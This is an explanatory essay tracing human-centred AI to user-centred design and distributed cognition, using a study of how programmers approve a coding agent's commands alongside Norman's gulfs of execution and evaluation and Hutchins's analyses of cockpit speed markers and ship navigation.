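# Human-centred AI design and its origins in user-centred design and distributed cognition

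## What is human-centred AI, and what came before it?

Human-centred AI is a group of approaches to AI design that aim to extend people's abilities and keep people in meaningful control of what AI systems do. The label dates from about 2019, but most of the ideas are older. They come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design usable ones, and from cognitive science, which combines psychology, computer science and other disciplines to study how thinking works. User-centred design and distributed cognition, two bodies of work from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), are especially important. User-centred design means designing a system around its users' goals, abilities and limits, and testing it with them repeatedly. Distributed cognition is Edwin Hutchins's theory that cognitive processes, such as remembering, can span several people,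 their tools and their surroundings.

### A programmer and a coding agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. One example is Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, which says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the tool's older default setting, under which users had to approve every file change and command. This is a simple form of human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system and intervening to prevent or reduce harm.

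It seems to work badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%, which proves little by itself, since most of the requests were probably for harmless commands. So the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped the text of one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

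There are reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But low stakes would not explain why people got worse as a session went on. (It's possible that the testers who had got through fifty requests were hastier people to begin with.)

A designer who wants to fix this could look at the screen, where perhaps the request should make a dangerous command look dangerous. The designer could also look at the person, who may be tired or may not know what the command does. Or the designer could look at the whole arrangement, including how many requests arrive in an hour, what software has already checked, and whether the programmer can undo a mistake. This is a choice of unit of analysis, the thing whose behaviour a theory is meant to explain.

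Anthropic's data partly support the widest choice. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole jobs, so they don't approve everything. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single command does, so the two rates don't measure the same vigilance. Some of the oversight has also moved away from the screen where users approve requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands through without a request, and a designer who studied only the request screen would miss those commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on an earlier study by the company, adds that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

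The approval request is also a representation, meaning anything that carries information for a system, such as a memory, a spoken number or a mark on a dial. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) gives the example of people who leave a file's icon beside the trash can on a computer desktop to remind themselves to delete it. The icon's position saves them from having to remember, even though it is unrelated to where the file is stored on the disk. A line of command text represents what is about to happen to the programmer's files, but it helps only if the programmer reads and understands it.

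### Three uses of "human-centred"

People use the phrase in at least three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

Human-centred AI sometimes means a design process in which designers study the people who will use a system, build a trial version, watch people use it and then change it. In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) writes that a central tenet of human-computer interaction is that formal rules alone cannot produce a good design for any complex interaction, so designers have to try interfaces out with people, preferably early and often.

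Human-centred AI can also mean a goal. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, wants AI to augment and empower people, not harm or replace them, and wants humans to keep final authority. Following a human-centred design process doesn't guarantee this goal. For example, a company could repeatedly test a slot machine with gamblers and end up with one that takes their money faster. Increasing people's abilities can also conflict with keeping them in control. An agent that runs unattended for an hour may get more done for its user but leave the user less say over each step.

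Human-centred AI is also a policy slogan. Xu places it alongside the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, as part of a wider effort to align AI with human values. Xu also proposes to judge AI's success partly by whether it safeguards human dignity. Hardly anyone would object to that criterion, but it doesn't tell a designer what to build.

The approval request is human-centred in the slogan's sense, because a person approves every step. It does poorly by the goal, because a person who stops one dangerous command in seven is not in meaningful control. Anthropic's experiment is a fair example of the process, since the company tested a design with people and then changed it, but following the process does not show whether the replacement leaves users with more control.

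### Licklider and Engelbart

It is easy to mistake similarity for descent in a history of ideas, so "influence" here means a documented citation, a shared author or a shared institution. Pieces of work that are only similar are called parallels.

The wish to extend human ability with computers is nearly as old as AI research. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) began from a small study in which the American psychologist tried, in 1957, to record what he did during his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. To compare six experiments on speech, he spent several hours putting their data into the same form, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was the only subject, and he hoped that he wasn't typical.

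Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program covered. Computers would do the routine work. He contrasted this with automation, in which machines take over work that people used to do. In some large automated systems of his day, the remaining operators mainly did what engineers could not feasibly automate. He wrote that they were "there more to help than to be helped". A programmer facing a fiftieth approval request is in much the same position, since the official role is to judge but in practice the programmer is a part the system still needs.

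Licklider conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, ending the partnership, and said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen might be "10 or 500". His case for human judgement therefore rested on what computers could not yet do. Xu's requirement that people keep final authority still applies when machines improve, so it needs a different justification.

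In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart took a larger unit of analysis. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. His example was an architect who designs a hillside building on a three-foot-wide screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the view after each change. When the architect checks for glare, the computer works out that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

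Engelbart saw the computer as one part of a larger system he wanted to improve. The system consisted of a person and the language, artifacts (physical tools) and methods the person was trained to use, and he attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system. He also expected a change in one part to affect the others. For example, a machine that copied passages from old drafts into new ones would save typing time, but it would also change how a writer composed, because the writer could put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them later.

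This is very close to distributed cognition, which came three decades later. The reference list of the San Diego group's 2000 research programme includes neither Engelbart nor Licklider. One list can't rule out indirect influence, but by the test above the similarity counts as a parallel.

### Two fields that competed

For decades, AI and human-computer interaction developed mostly separately, although both deal with computers and intelligent behaviour. Grudin, who trained as a psychologist at San Diego and then worked on interaction inside several AI groups, attributes this separation to differences in goals and funding. Many of AI's founders were mathematicians and logicians who wanted to build a rival to human intelligence. They needed expensive computers, and their government sponsors could wait a long time for results. Interaction researchers came largely from psychology and worked on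 products that were about to reach a mass market.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. If AI researchers were right about that schedule, the other field hardly mattered, because such a machine could presumably design its own screen layouts.

The fields also competed for the same funds and students, and on Grudin's account one tended to do well when the other did badly. Around 1960, when early enthusiasm for AI had faded, managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for two very large computers. Ivan Sutherland, a graduate student, got access and built Sketchpad, which introduced the first graphical user interface. In the next, longer downturn, the Lighthill Report of 1973 led Britain to cut nearly all its AI funding, and the US defence research agency ARPA ended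 its large speech-understanding programme in 1975. Over roughly the following decade, influential interaction laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and San Diego. AI funding recovered in the 1980s, and MCC, an American research consortium, turned down some interaction projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

The alternation between AI and interaction research is loose, even on Grudin's own dates. The main professional group for interaction research, SIGCHI, formed in 1982, and the Macintosh made graphical interfaces a commercial success in 1985, both during an AI boom. MCC used its AI money to hire many interaction researchers, including Grudin. He presents his history as one perspective, and it centres on the community around SIGCHI. *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction* traces an older branch, engineering psychology, to the Second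 World War, when simple flaws in aircraft controls and escape hatches led to the loss of aircraft and thousands of casualties.

Lieberman (2009), writing in the same magazine issue as Grudin, put more weight on what the two sides thought of each other's fields. Interaction researchers thought AI was unreliable, and AI researchers thought interfaces were cosmetic. Lieberman considered both views unjustified and argued that intelligent interfaces would benefit enormously from user-centred design and testing. The two explanations are compatible, since people who compete for grants have a reason to think poorly of each other's work.

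Grudin wrote in 2009 that computers are not dangerous as long as they remain tools under the control of people who understand the context. Oversight of a coding agent can fall short of both conditions. An agent that plans and carries out its own steps is less clearly a tool under human control, and a programmer who approves its commands without reading them does not understand the context.

### From San Diego to human-centred AI

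San Diego was the main exception to the separation. The university hosted the first Cognitive Science conference in 1979 and was a centre for the revival of neural network research in the early 1980s. Its psychologist Donald Norman published in AI venues and led university participation in the early conferences on human-computer interaction. According to Grudin, almost all the cognitive scientists who engaged with human-computer interaction worked at San Diego or had spent time there.

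The evidence of influence between user-centred design and distributed cognition is strong. Hutchins, James Hollan and Norman wrote a chapter together in *User Centered System Design*, the 1986 volume that Norman edited with Stephen Draper. Hutchins later set out his theory at length in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation aboard US Navy ships.

In 2000 Hutchins joined Hollan and David Kirsh in proposing distributed cognition as a new foundation for the study of human-computer interaction that would ensure "a human-centered focus". They analysed all the elements that take part in a process together, so their unit of analysis could be a ship's bridge or an airline cockpit, whereas most theories of cognition had covered only the individual. They wanted researchers to observe people at work, use experiments to settle what observation could not, design new tools from the results,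 and then observe again. They had done parts of this on separate projects, but said that the integrated programme did not yet exist.

The term "human-centred AI" appeared about two decades later. Xu credits the idea to Xu's own 2019 paper and a 2020 paper by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Since Xu helped found the field, this account deserves some caution, and "about 2019" is safest as a date for the term. Xu explicitly acknowledges the debt to San Diego. Xu compares the present with the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built systems for experts and neglected everyone else, and cites Norman's 1986 work as the response.

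Xu also argues that AI changes the design problem because ordinary software follows fixed rules and waits for instructions, while an AI system's output is probabilistic, its behaviour can change as it learns, and it may act without being asked. Some of this contrast is overdrawn. Xu's comparison gives older computing no complementarity between person and machine, yet Licklider based his whole 1960 proposal on their complementary strengths. The point about unpredictable behaviour is harder to dismiss. If designers test a conventional program with twenty people, the next person will get the same program, whereas an AI system may behave in ways that nobody saw in the test.

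## What is user-centred design?

User-centred design starts from a mismatch between what people want and what machines let them control. In *Cognitive Engineering*, his chapter of the San Diego volume, Norman (1986) described this as a mismatch between psychological and physical variables. People think of their goals in psychological terms, such as warm water or a letter that looks right, while a machine has physical states, such as the position of a valve or the characters in a file. Somebody has to translate between the two, and Norman thought the designer should be mostly responsible for making this easy.

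### Two taps and a refrigerator

Norman's simplest example is a bath with separate hot and cold taps. The bather cares about how fast the water comes out and how warm it is, but the taps control the flows of hot and cold water separately. The total flow is the sum of the two, and the temperature depends on their ratio.

Separate hot and cold taps make it awkward to adjust the temperature of a bath. Suppose the hot water is at 60°C, the cold water is at 10°C, and each tap runs at 5 litres a minute. The bath gets 10 litres a minute at 35°C. To get 40°C at the same rate, the bather has to turn the hot tap up to 6 litres a minute and the cold tap down to 4. Turning up only the hot tap also works, but it takes 7.5 litres a minute of hot water and the bath fills 25% faster. Changing only the temperature therefore takes two coordinated movements. The bather also has to know which tap is which and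 which way each one turns. If the taps have separate spouts, it can be hard to tell whether the mixture is right.

Spouts that mix hot and cold water made the result easier to judge. The next design was a single control that changes the flow when moved one way and the temperature when moved the other. Norman considered this clearly better, but it hides the mechanism, which may make it a little harder for first-time users to understand.

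Norman's own refrigerator was worse than the bath. It had a freezer, a fresh-food compartment and a control labelled for each, but the two controls interacted. The instruction plate listed combinations of settings without explaining them, and included an instruction to allow 24 hours for the temperatures to settle.

Norman suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling unit and one thermostat, so neither control could do what its label suggested. Perhaps one control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. If the thermostat was in the fresh-food section, sending more cold air to the freezer would leave the fresh food warmer, so the thermostat would keep the cooling unit running longer and the freezer would get even colder. Owners who didn't know this would have little hope of working it out by experiment, because they could easily forget by the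 next day what they had changed. Norman thought that a good description of the mechanism would probably have made the controls workable without changing the hardware. The owner lacked a conceptual model, an idea of how something works that is good enough to predict what it will do.

### The two gulfs

Norman described the problem as two gulfs. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the actions a system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what a system shows of its state and what a person needs to know to judge that state. The bather who has to move two taps at once faces a gulf of execution. The refrigerator has both gulfs, and the 24-hour delay makes the gulf of evaluation much wider.

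In a footnote, Norman credits James Hollan and Edwin Hutchins with emphasising the discrepancy between user and system, and with suggesting that it is like a gulf that user and designer must bridge. They came up with the metaphor while revising the chapter that the three wrote together. So Hutchins helped to supply the central idea of user-centred design, though this doesn't show that his theory of distributed cognition already existed in 1986.

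To cross the gulfs, Norman's user goes through seven stages. His example is a person who has printed a draft of a letter and doesn't like how it looks:

1. Establish the goal: a letter that conveys its message and looks right.
2. Form an intention: change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs.
3. Specify the actions: work out the editing commands that will replace every ".pp" in the file with ".sp".
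4. Execute them: type the commands.
5. Perceive the result: look at a new printout.
6. Interpret it: see that the paragraphs are now blocks.
7. Evaluate it: decide whether the letter looks better.

Stages two to four cross the gulf of execution, and stages five to seven cross the gulf of evaluation. Between typing the commands and looking at the result, the writer also has to format the file and print it. These extra steps are needed only because the screen shows codes instead of the finished page.

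Norman called this an approximate theory. He did not believe the mind has seven distinct stages, and he had used four in two earlier talks. People also skip stages, repeat them or start in the middle. An operator who monitors a complex process may begin with an alarm, diagnose it, and only then form a goal. The operator must later evaluate the diagnosis as well as the action. Much of human oversight also starts this way, so the gulf of evaluation comes first.

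Designers can't put their own conceptual model into a user's head. Users build one from what they encounter, including the controls, the manual and the error messages, all of which Norman called the system image. He thought getting the conceptual model right mattered more than any other part of the design. The early spreadsheet program VisiCalc had cryptic, error-prone commands, but it succeeded because it matched how accountants and budget planners already thought about their work. One of its two designers was a business student who needed such a tool.

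Norman also saw a conflict, which AI has since made more important, between having tools act on users' intentions and keeping users in control. He enjoyed a program for building pinball games, but his games never worked properly, and he wished the tools would do "as I am intending, not as I am doing". But he warned that a powerful, "intelligent" system can turn its user into a passive observer who controls neither what happens nor how. He wanted tools to make their operations and assumptions visible, but did not claim to know how much intelligence they should have.

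### Direct manipulation

If a word processor shows the page as it will print, the writer doesn't need to format the file to see what has changed. This is a feature of direct manipulation, Ben Shneiderman's term for systems that keep the object of interest continuously visible, let people act on it physically instead of typing complex commands, and immediately show the effect of each small, reversible step. Xu credits Shneiderman as an originator of human-centred AI.

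In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) tried to explain why these interfaces feel natural. They imagined a statistics program in which the user draws lines from columns of data to the axes of a graph. If the points fall into two clusters, the user can circle one and analyse it separately.

Part of their explanation is distance, meaning how much mental work a person must do to cross the gulfs. In their example, a person controls how fast water rises in a tank. A meter that shows only the current level provides all the necessary information, but the person has to watch it, remember earlier readings and estimate the rate. Displaying the rate removes that work.

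Semantic distance concerns whether a system lets the user work directly with the things they care about. Articulatory distance concerns the form of an action or display. Moving a mouse to move a cursor involves little articulatory distance because the action resembles its effect. Distance also depends on the task. For example, a middle C is easier to produce on a piano than on a violin, but a violinist has more direct control over vibrato.

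The other part is engagement. Most older interfaces worked like a conversation, in which the user described what should happen and the computer reported back. In a direct manipulation interface, the user acts on a "model world" and watches it change, so the computer no longer seems to be an intermediary.

Hutchins and colleagues warned that practice can make an interface feel easy to use without improving its design. An expert in the text editor vi told them that thinking "delete that word" was enough to make the fingers type "dw" automatically. The gulf between the intention and the command was as wide as ever, but the user had learned to cross it quickly. Praise from experienced users is therefore weak evidence for a design.

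Direct manipulation also has costs:

- It suits repetitive work badly. Someone who wants to do the same thing to a thousand files is better off writing a script.
- It has trouble with abstractions, such as the difference between one object and a whole class of objects.
- It makes the user responsible for precision, which the computer could sometimes handle better.
- An interface that fits one kind of task closely may make other tasks difficult or impossible.
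- It doesn't help people who don't understand the task. If they can't form a sensible intention, a transparent interface just exposes them to the difficulty.

The most serious worry in "Direct Manipulation Interfaces" is that an interface built around how people already think would never give them new ways to think. The paper expects direct manipulation to replace many existing interfaces, but conventional programming languages to survive because there is "great power in descriptions". With a coding agent, users again describe what they want instead of doing it directly. They gain the power of description, but may lose sight of the files that the agent is changing.

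### Designing by testing

Norman hoped for a science that would make a first design nearly right, with testing and refinement to follow. John Gould and Clayton Lewis expected less of first designs. In *Designing for usability* (1985), they set out three principles: focus on users early and continually, measure how people actually use the system, and test and change it as often as necessary.

*The 1984 Olympic Message System* (Gould, Boies and colleagues, 1987) reports on 450 designers and developers who wrote down the steps they would recommend for designing an office system. Although the three principles may sound obvious, 26% mentioned none of them and another 35% mentioned only one.

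The same paper describes a project that followed them, the Olympic Message System, which provided voicemail in 12 languages for the roughly 10,000 athletes and officials at the Los Angeles games. Before writing any code, the team wrote out imaginary phone calls, showing each prompt and each key the caller would press. People's comments on these scripts led the team to drop several planned functions, including one that told senders whether a recipient had heard their message. The team then simulated the service on a computer terminal, with an experimenter reading the prompts aloud. These tests showed, for example, that callers couldn't cope with a spoken menu of four options. The team revised the English user guide for athletes more than 200 times. When a powerful person proposed rewriting it, the team invited that person to test the new version on about 25 users and compare the results.

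Gould and colleagues also gave an example of a measurable goal for a shop terminal. After 30 minutes of training, a temporary clerk should be able to process a purchase in 1.5 minutes, asking a supervisor no more than 0.3 questions on average. This goal is much better than "easy to use" because testing can show that a design fails to meet it.

The message system ran around the clock for four weeks without going down completely, and 40% of the athletes and officials used it. It's less clear that this success came from the principles. Cockton (2008) argues in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles* that Gould and his co-authors derived the principles after the fact from an earlier voicemail project, and that basic good design explains their successes better than user research or formal measurement. Cockton also points out that the surveyed designers were volunteers at IBM talks and classes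 on human factors.

The Olympic project is a partial answer, since the team set out to test principles it already had. But nobody built a comparison message system without those principles, and the people who judged the project a success had run it themselves. I put most weight on the faults the team found before launch, such as the four-option menu. They show that testing catches mistakes, though not that it produces good designs.

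The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later standardized this approach, first as ISO 13407 and then as ISO 9241-210. The current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), sets out six principles. Designers should base a design on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, involve users throughout, use evaluation with users to guide the design, repeat the process, consider the whole user experience and draw on several disciplines. ISO confirmed this edition in 2025.

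The standard uses "human-centred" where Norman wrote "user-centred". ISO explains that the change emphasises effects on other stakeholders as well as those normally considered users, but adds that in practice people often treat the terms as synonyms. The standard covers only process and does not address health and safety in detail.

### The gulfs in a prompt

People can tell a language model what they want in ordinary words. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models narrow the gulf of execution but may widen the gulf of evaluation, since the same prompt can produce many different outputs.

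They also propose a third gulf, the "gulf of envisioning", between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. Their example is a toast for a friend's retirement. "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably produce something generic. A better prompt might mention the retirement, a five-minute limit, a humorous twist and golf. To write it, the user has to work out what the task involves, how to put it into words and what a good result would look like. Someone who skips this planning also has little to judge the draft against, and may accept it because it reads well.

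It's debatable whether this is a new gulf. Norman already counted forming an intention as the first step across the gulf of execution, and his letter-writer had to turn "improve the appearance" into something more specific. *Texterial* (2026), a paper on writing with language models, treats the difficulty of giving instructions in open-ended language as part of the gulf of execution. But Subramonyam and colleagues are right to emphasise the user's intention, which interface research mostly took as given. An empty prompt box, unlike a menu, doesn't show people what they could ask for.

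There is some evidence from people at work. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, gave eight people a trial agent that paused after each step, and asked them to work out what a food warehouse should reorder. The problems fell under all three gulfs:

- Execution: five people hesitated to correct a step, because they couldn't predict what the correction would change later.
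- Evaluation: four complained that the spreadsheet showed new values but hid the calculations behind them.
- Envisioning: three struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions, and all eight wanted help in knowing what to question.

Most of the eight were computer scientists or engineers, and all used language models often, so less experienced people might well have more trouble. The team then built a new agent that explains its steps and lets users edit them, and compared it with an ordinary agent in a study of sixteen people. Sabouri and colleagues report that people using the new agent caught errors they would have missed by reviewing only the finished spreadsheet.

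People who delegate work to spreadsheet agents have to evaluate the process as well as the result, a need that Norman's stages leave out. His letter-writer carried out every step and so knew what had happened. With an agent, a total that looks correct may rest on a wrong assumption made several steps earlier.

One remedy is for the system to ask questions before it acts. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, includes a test of whether they ask for missing information. Another remedy is to let people discover what they want by trying things out. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) describes users who built document-processing pipelines with a language model and frequently revised their instructions after seeing the outputs. Some changed direction when they noticed a surprising pattern. This is Gould and Lewis's cycle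 of testing and revision, except that the user now does it during the task. Trying things out works less well when an agent's first attempt can do damage, such as deleting files.

### Norman's objection to human-centred design

In *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005), a column for the magazine *Interactions*, Norman argued that designers were accepting human-centred design without criticism and should design around activities instead. He defined an activity as a coordinated set of tasks. For example, catching up on the day's correspondence is an activity that includes tasks such as answering an email, looking things up and checking a calendar.

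Norman began his argument with successful tools that nobody designed by studying users. Cars have roughly the same controls everywhere, and people all over the world learn to drive them. Violins take years to learn and can injure their players. People eat and wake by the clock, at times that suit schedules more than bodies. In each case people adapted to the tool, contrary to the rule that technology should adapt to people. He thought these tools succeeded because they fitted the activity and people could understand why they worked as they did.

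Norman also thought that focusing on users could do harm. A design that suits one group may suit others less, and people's needs change as they gain skill. Companies that grant every request end up with complicated, incoherent software. Designers who study one screen at a time can make each screen excellent but still support the user's sequence of actions badly. Norman pointed to Southwest Airlines, which refused its passengers' two most common requests, reserved seats and baggage transfer to other airlines, to keep the fast turnarounds that made it cheap and reliable. Passengers complained but kept flying with it.

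The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Early car makers tried tillers, rods and various hand controls before the present arrangement emerged, and Norman says that builders improved everyday objects using feedback from customers. These designs were therefore tested and revised with users over decades. The examples also leave out the tools that failed. Norman concedes that his advice is dangerous, since most designers lack the deep understanding needed to ignore their users safely.

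His complaint about screens and sequences is more convincing. The stated principles of human-centred design already covered tasks. Gould and colleagues' first principle in 1987 was an early focus on "users and tasks", and ISO's first principle includes tasks too. But Cockton notes that "and tasks" had disappeared from the name of Gould's principle by 1997. This matters for a coding agent's approval requests, because a designer could test one request, find that people understand it, and never learn what happens after fifty of them.

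The column provoked debate. UXCentric's *Whoa, Big Fella!* (2005), a practitioner's blog post, agreed that designers shouldn't rely only on human-centred methods, and said its author already analysed activities and tasks. In *HCD harmful?*, Norman replied to readers who thought he had renounced his earlier work. He said his position had changed more in emphasis than in substance, and that human-centred design had shrunk to page-by-page analysis that ignored interruptions and vague goals. He now put most weight on what happens when things go wrong, and said designers should work through the steps a person might take after an error and offer a way forward at each one.

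Miller (2005) raised a different objection in a mailing-list reply, *Human-Centered Design 99% bad*. Drawing on the work of Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, Miller argued that designers should make the possibilities and constraints of a situation visible, so that people can create their own activity to suit it. This matters most when the activity is new. Norman's drivers and violinists were doing things people had practised for generations, whereas people have supervised coding agents for only a few years. Designing around how people supervise them today may entrench a practice that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

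## What is distributed cognition?

Distributed cognition is a theory that treats a group of people and their tools, such as a crew with its instruments, as a single cognitive system. Hutchins developed it from his studies aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s and later in airliner cockpits. He also helped to develop Norman's metaphor of the two gulfs, but that metaphor covers only one person using one machine.

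Cognitive scientists usually explain what a person does by asking how the mind represents information, transforms those representations and passes them on. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), asks the same questions about a whole cockpit. One advantage is that researchers can observe much of the evidence directly. They can see the printed card, hear the spoken number and watch a pilot set a dial, whereas they can't look inside a pilot's head.

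### Landing an MD-80

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. If the aircraft flies too slowly, the wings stall, meaning they no longer produce enough lift, and the aircraft abruptly loses height. Before landing, crews therefore enlarge the wings by extending slats, normally at the front edge, and flaps, normally at the back. Each setting has its own minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a safe margin above stalling speed. Fast air puts too much load on the slats and flaps, so airlines instruct crews to wait until the aircraft has slowed almost to the minimum for its present setting before extending them further. The crew has to match a series of speeds to a series of wing settings fairly precisely, and the speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

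Hutchins's example is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots. The flying pilot controls the aircraft, while the monitoring pilot talks to air traffic control, runs the checklists and operates the other systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they still have time to spare, they prepare the speeds:

1. The monitoring pilot reads the aircraft's weight, 121,600 lb, from a display on the instrument panel.
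2. From a booklet with a card for every 2,000 lb, the monitoring pilot selects the 122,000 lb card and puts it where both pilots can see it.
3. The monitoring pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot reads them back.
4. Each pilot slides four markers, known as speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots.

| Marker | Meaning | What the crew does as the needle approaches it |
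|---|---|---|
| 227 knots | Minimum speed with slats and flaps in | Extends the slats |
| 177 knots | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps in | Extends the flaps to 11° or 15° |
| 152 knots | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps at 15° | Extends the flaps to 28° or 40° |
| 128 knots | Landing speed with flaps at 40° | Holds the landing speed |

Someone calculated these speeds before printing the booklet, so the pilots don't have to. Each card lists a weight and its speeds together, which means a pilot who picks the card for the right weight also gets the right speeds. Picking the wrong card gives the wrong speeds, but the card normally sits a few inches below the weight display, where either pilot can compare the two at any time.

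As the aircraft slows, the needle on each airspeed dial moves anticlockwise towards the first marker. When it gets close, the flying pilot calls for "Flaps 0", the setting with the slats out, and the monitoring pilot moves a lever to the matching label. Because of the markers, the flying pilot only has to see that the needle is near one, and doesn't have to remember the number 227, read the current speed from the scale and compare the two. Pilots still have to know what each marker means, since the dial doesn't label the wing settings.

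A fifth marker, orange and inside the instrument, shows the target speed and is known to pilots as the salmon bug. On the final approach, the monitoring pilot has to speak up whenever the aircraft strays more than five knots from the target. The pilot can check this without mental subtraction because the base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide on this part of the scale, so it covers about five knots on either side of the target. If the target is 128 knots, the marker covers roughly 123 to 133. At 131 the needle still points at the marker, so the monitoring pilot can stay quiet. If the needle moves past the edge to 135, the pilot calls out that the aircraft is fast.

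This trick only gives a yes or no answer. At 500 feet the monitoring pilot has to report the actual difference, for example "plus four", which requires a closer look at the scale. The spoken report also lets the flying pilot keep watching the runway and the angle of descent.

Pilots worked out for themselves that they could use the salmon bug as a ruler; nobody designed it for that. An engineer who had specified the airspeed indicator for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification didn't state how wide the bug's base should be. On the drawings, the base just fits between the dial's ten-knot marks, so that it never hides more than one of them.

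### Why the markers are not memory aids

Norman, among others, had called speed bugs memory aids. Hutchins disagreed, arguing that the markers don't improve the pilot's memory, because they replace a task that needs memory with one that mostly needs eyesight. In his words, they are "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

His argument depends on the idea of a functional system, which he took from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. A functional system is a set of people and tools brought together to perform one task, in this case matching the wing settings to the speed. One functional system could do this without markers, using pilots who memorise numbers and compare them with the reading on the scale, while another uses markers and pilots who judge whether two things are close together. The two systems get the same result from different mental work, and it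 would be wrong to credit the improvement to the pilot's memory.

This distinction affects how to test a design. Someone who thinks of the markers as memory aids might check whether pilots can recite the speeds. But pilots may fly the approach perfectly well without being able to recite any of them, and may take too long to read the dial even if they can recite them all. Hutchins overstates the point a little, because he also suggests that reading, hearing and setting the speeds may fix them in the pilots' minds. The procedure around the markers could well help memory in the ordinary sense.

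In Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of *Cognition in the Wild*, the sociologist Bruno Latour thought Hutchins differed on this point from Norman, whom he called Hutchins's mentor. On Latour's reading, many theorists place a tool between a person's mental events, whereas Hutchins counts it as one of several things a person must coordinate to do a job. Latour quotes Hutchins as saying that no tool in his study had "amplified" any of its user's cognitive abilities. Each tool gave its user a different problem to solve.

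If the memory belongs to the cockpit, its reliability depends on where the speeds are at each moment:

| Where the speeds are | How long they last there | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of cards | The aircraft's working life | Whoever opens it |
| The selected card | The rest of the flight | Both pilots |
| Spoken numbers | As long as it takes to say them | Whoever is listening |
| Markers on the two dials | One approach | Both pilots, who can check each other's |
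| Pilots' memories | Unknown | The pilot concerned |

The markers let the crew do the work early and use the results ten or fifteen minutes later, when they are much busier. A radio call can easily make a pilot forget a number, but the markers stay in place. Hutchins concludes that a complete theory of individual memory would explain why the cockpit needs so many cards and markers, but not how the cockpit remembers. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether the cockpit literally remembers anything.

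### Fixing a ship's position

Hutchins came to this way of thinking partly by accident. In November 1980 he was on a Navy ship to study how its crew ran the steam engines. After most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the bridge for fresh air and found the navigation team more interesting. He started studying navigation himself in 1984, as a civilian psychologist in a Navy laboratory, and at first he still thought about how individuals reason. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recalls realising only after his first study period at sea how much it mattered that several people shared the thinking.

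One person can usually keep track of a ship's position in open water, but near a harbour there is too much for one person to do, so a team takes over. Charles Bazerman's contribution to the Keller and Bazerman symposium describes a team of up to ten people who normally fix the ship's position every three minutes. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short summary of the case, says they work in four connected areas of the bridge, including a sighting position on each side of the ship.

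Rogers and Ellis (1994), in another paper called *Distributed Cognition*, follow what happens to a bearing, which is the direction from the ship to a landmark:

1. A bearing taker on one side of the ship recognises a landmark on the shore and lines it up in an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale.
2. The bearing taker reads the number of degrees from the scale and reports it over a telephone circuit.
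3. A recorder in the pilothouse writes it in a log.
4. The plotter hears it from the recorder or reads it in the log.
5. The plotter draws the bearing on a paper chart.

For the last step, the plotter uses a hoey, a protractor with a long arm. Hutchins explains in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that the plotter sets the bearing on the protractor, lines it up with the chart's compass directions, places the arm across the landmark and draws a line. The ship must be somewhere on that line.

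Two such lines are enough to fix a position, but they will cross somewhere even if one of the bearings is wrong. Navigators can't detect the error from the crossing, so they draw a third line. Lines from perfect bearings would all meet at one point, but real ones form a small triangle. Seifert and Hutchins point out in *Learning from Error* that an error in any of the three bearings makes the triangle larger.

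Suppose a landmark is two nautical miles away. If the bearing is wrong by one degree, the line passes about 65 metres from the ship's true position. Writing 123 instead of 132 makes it miss by about 580 metres, and the triangle is obviously too big. The plotter can see that something has gone wrong without knowing the right answer.

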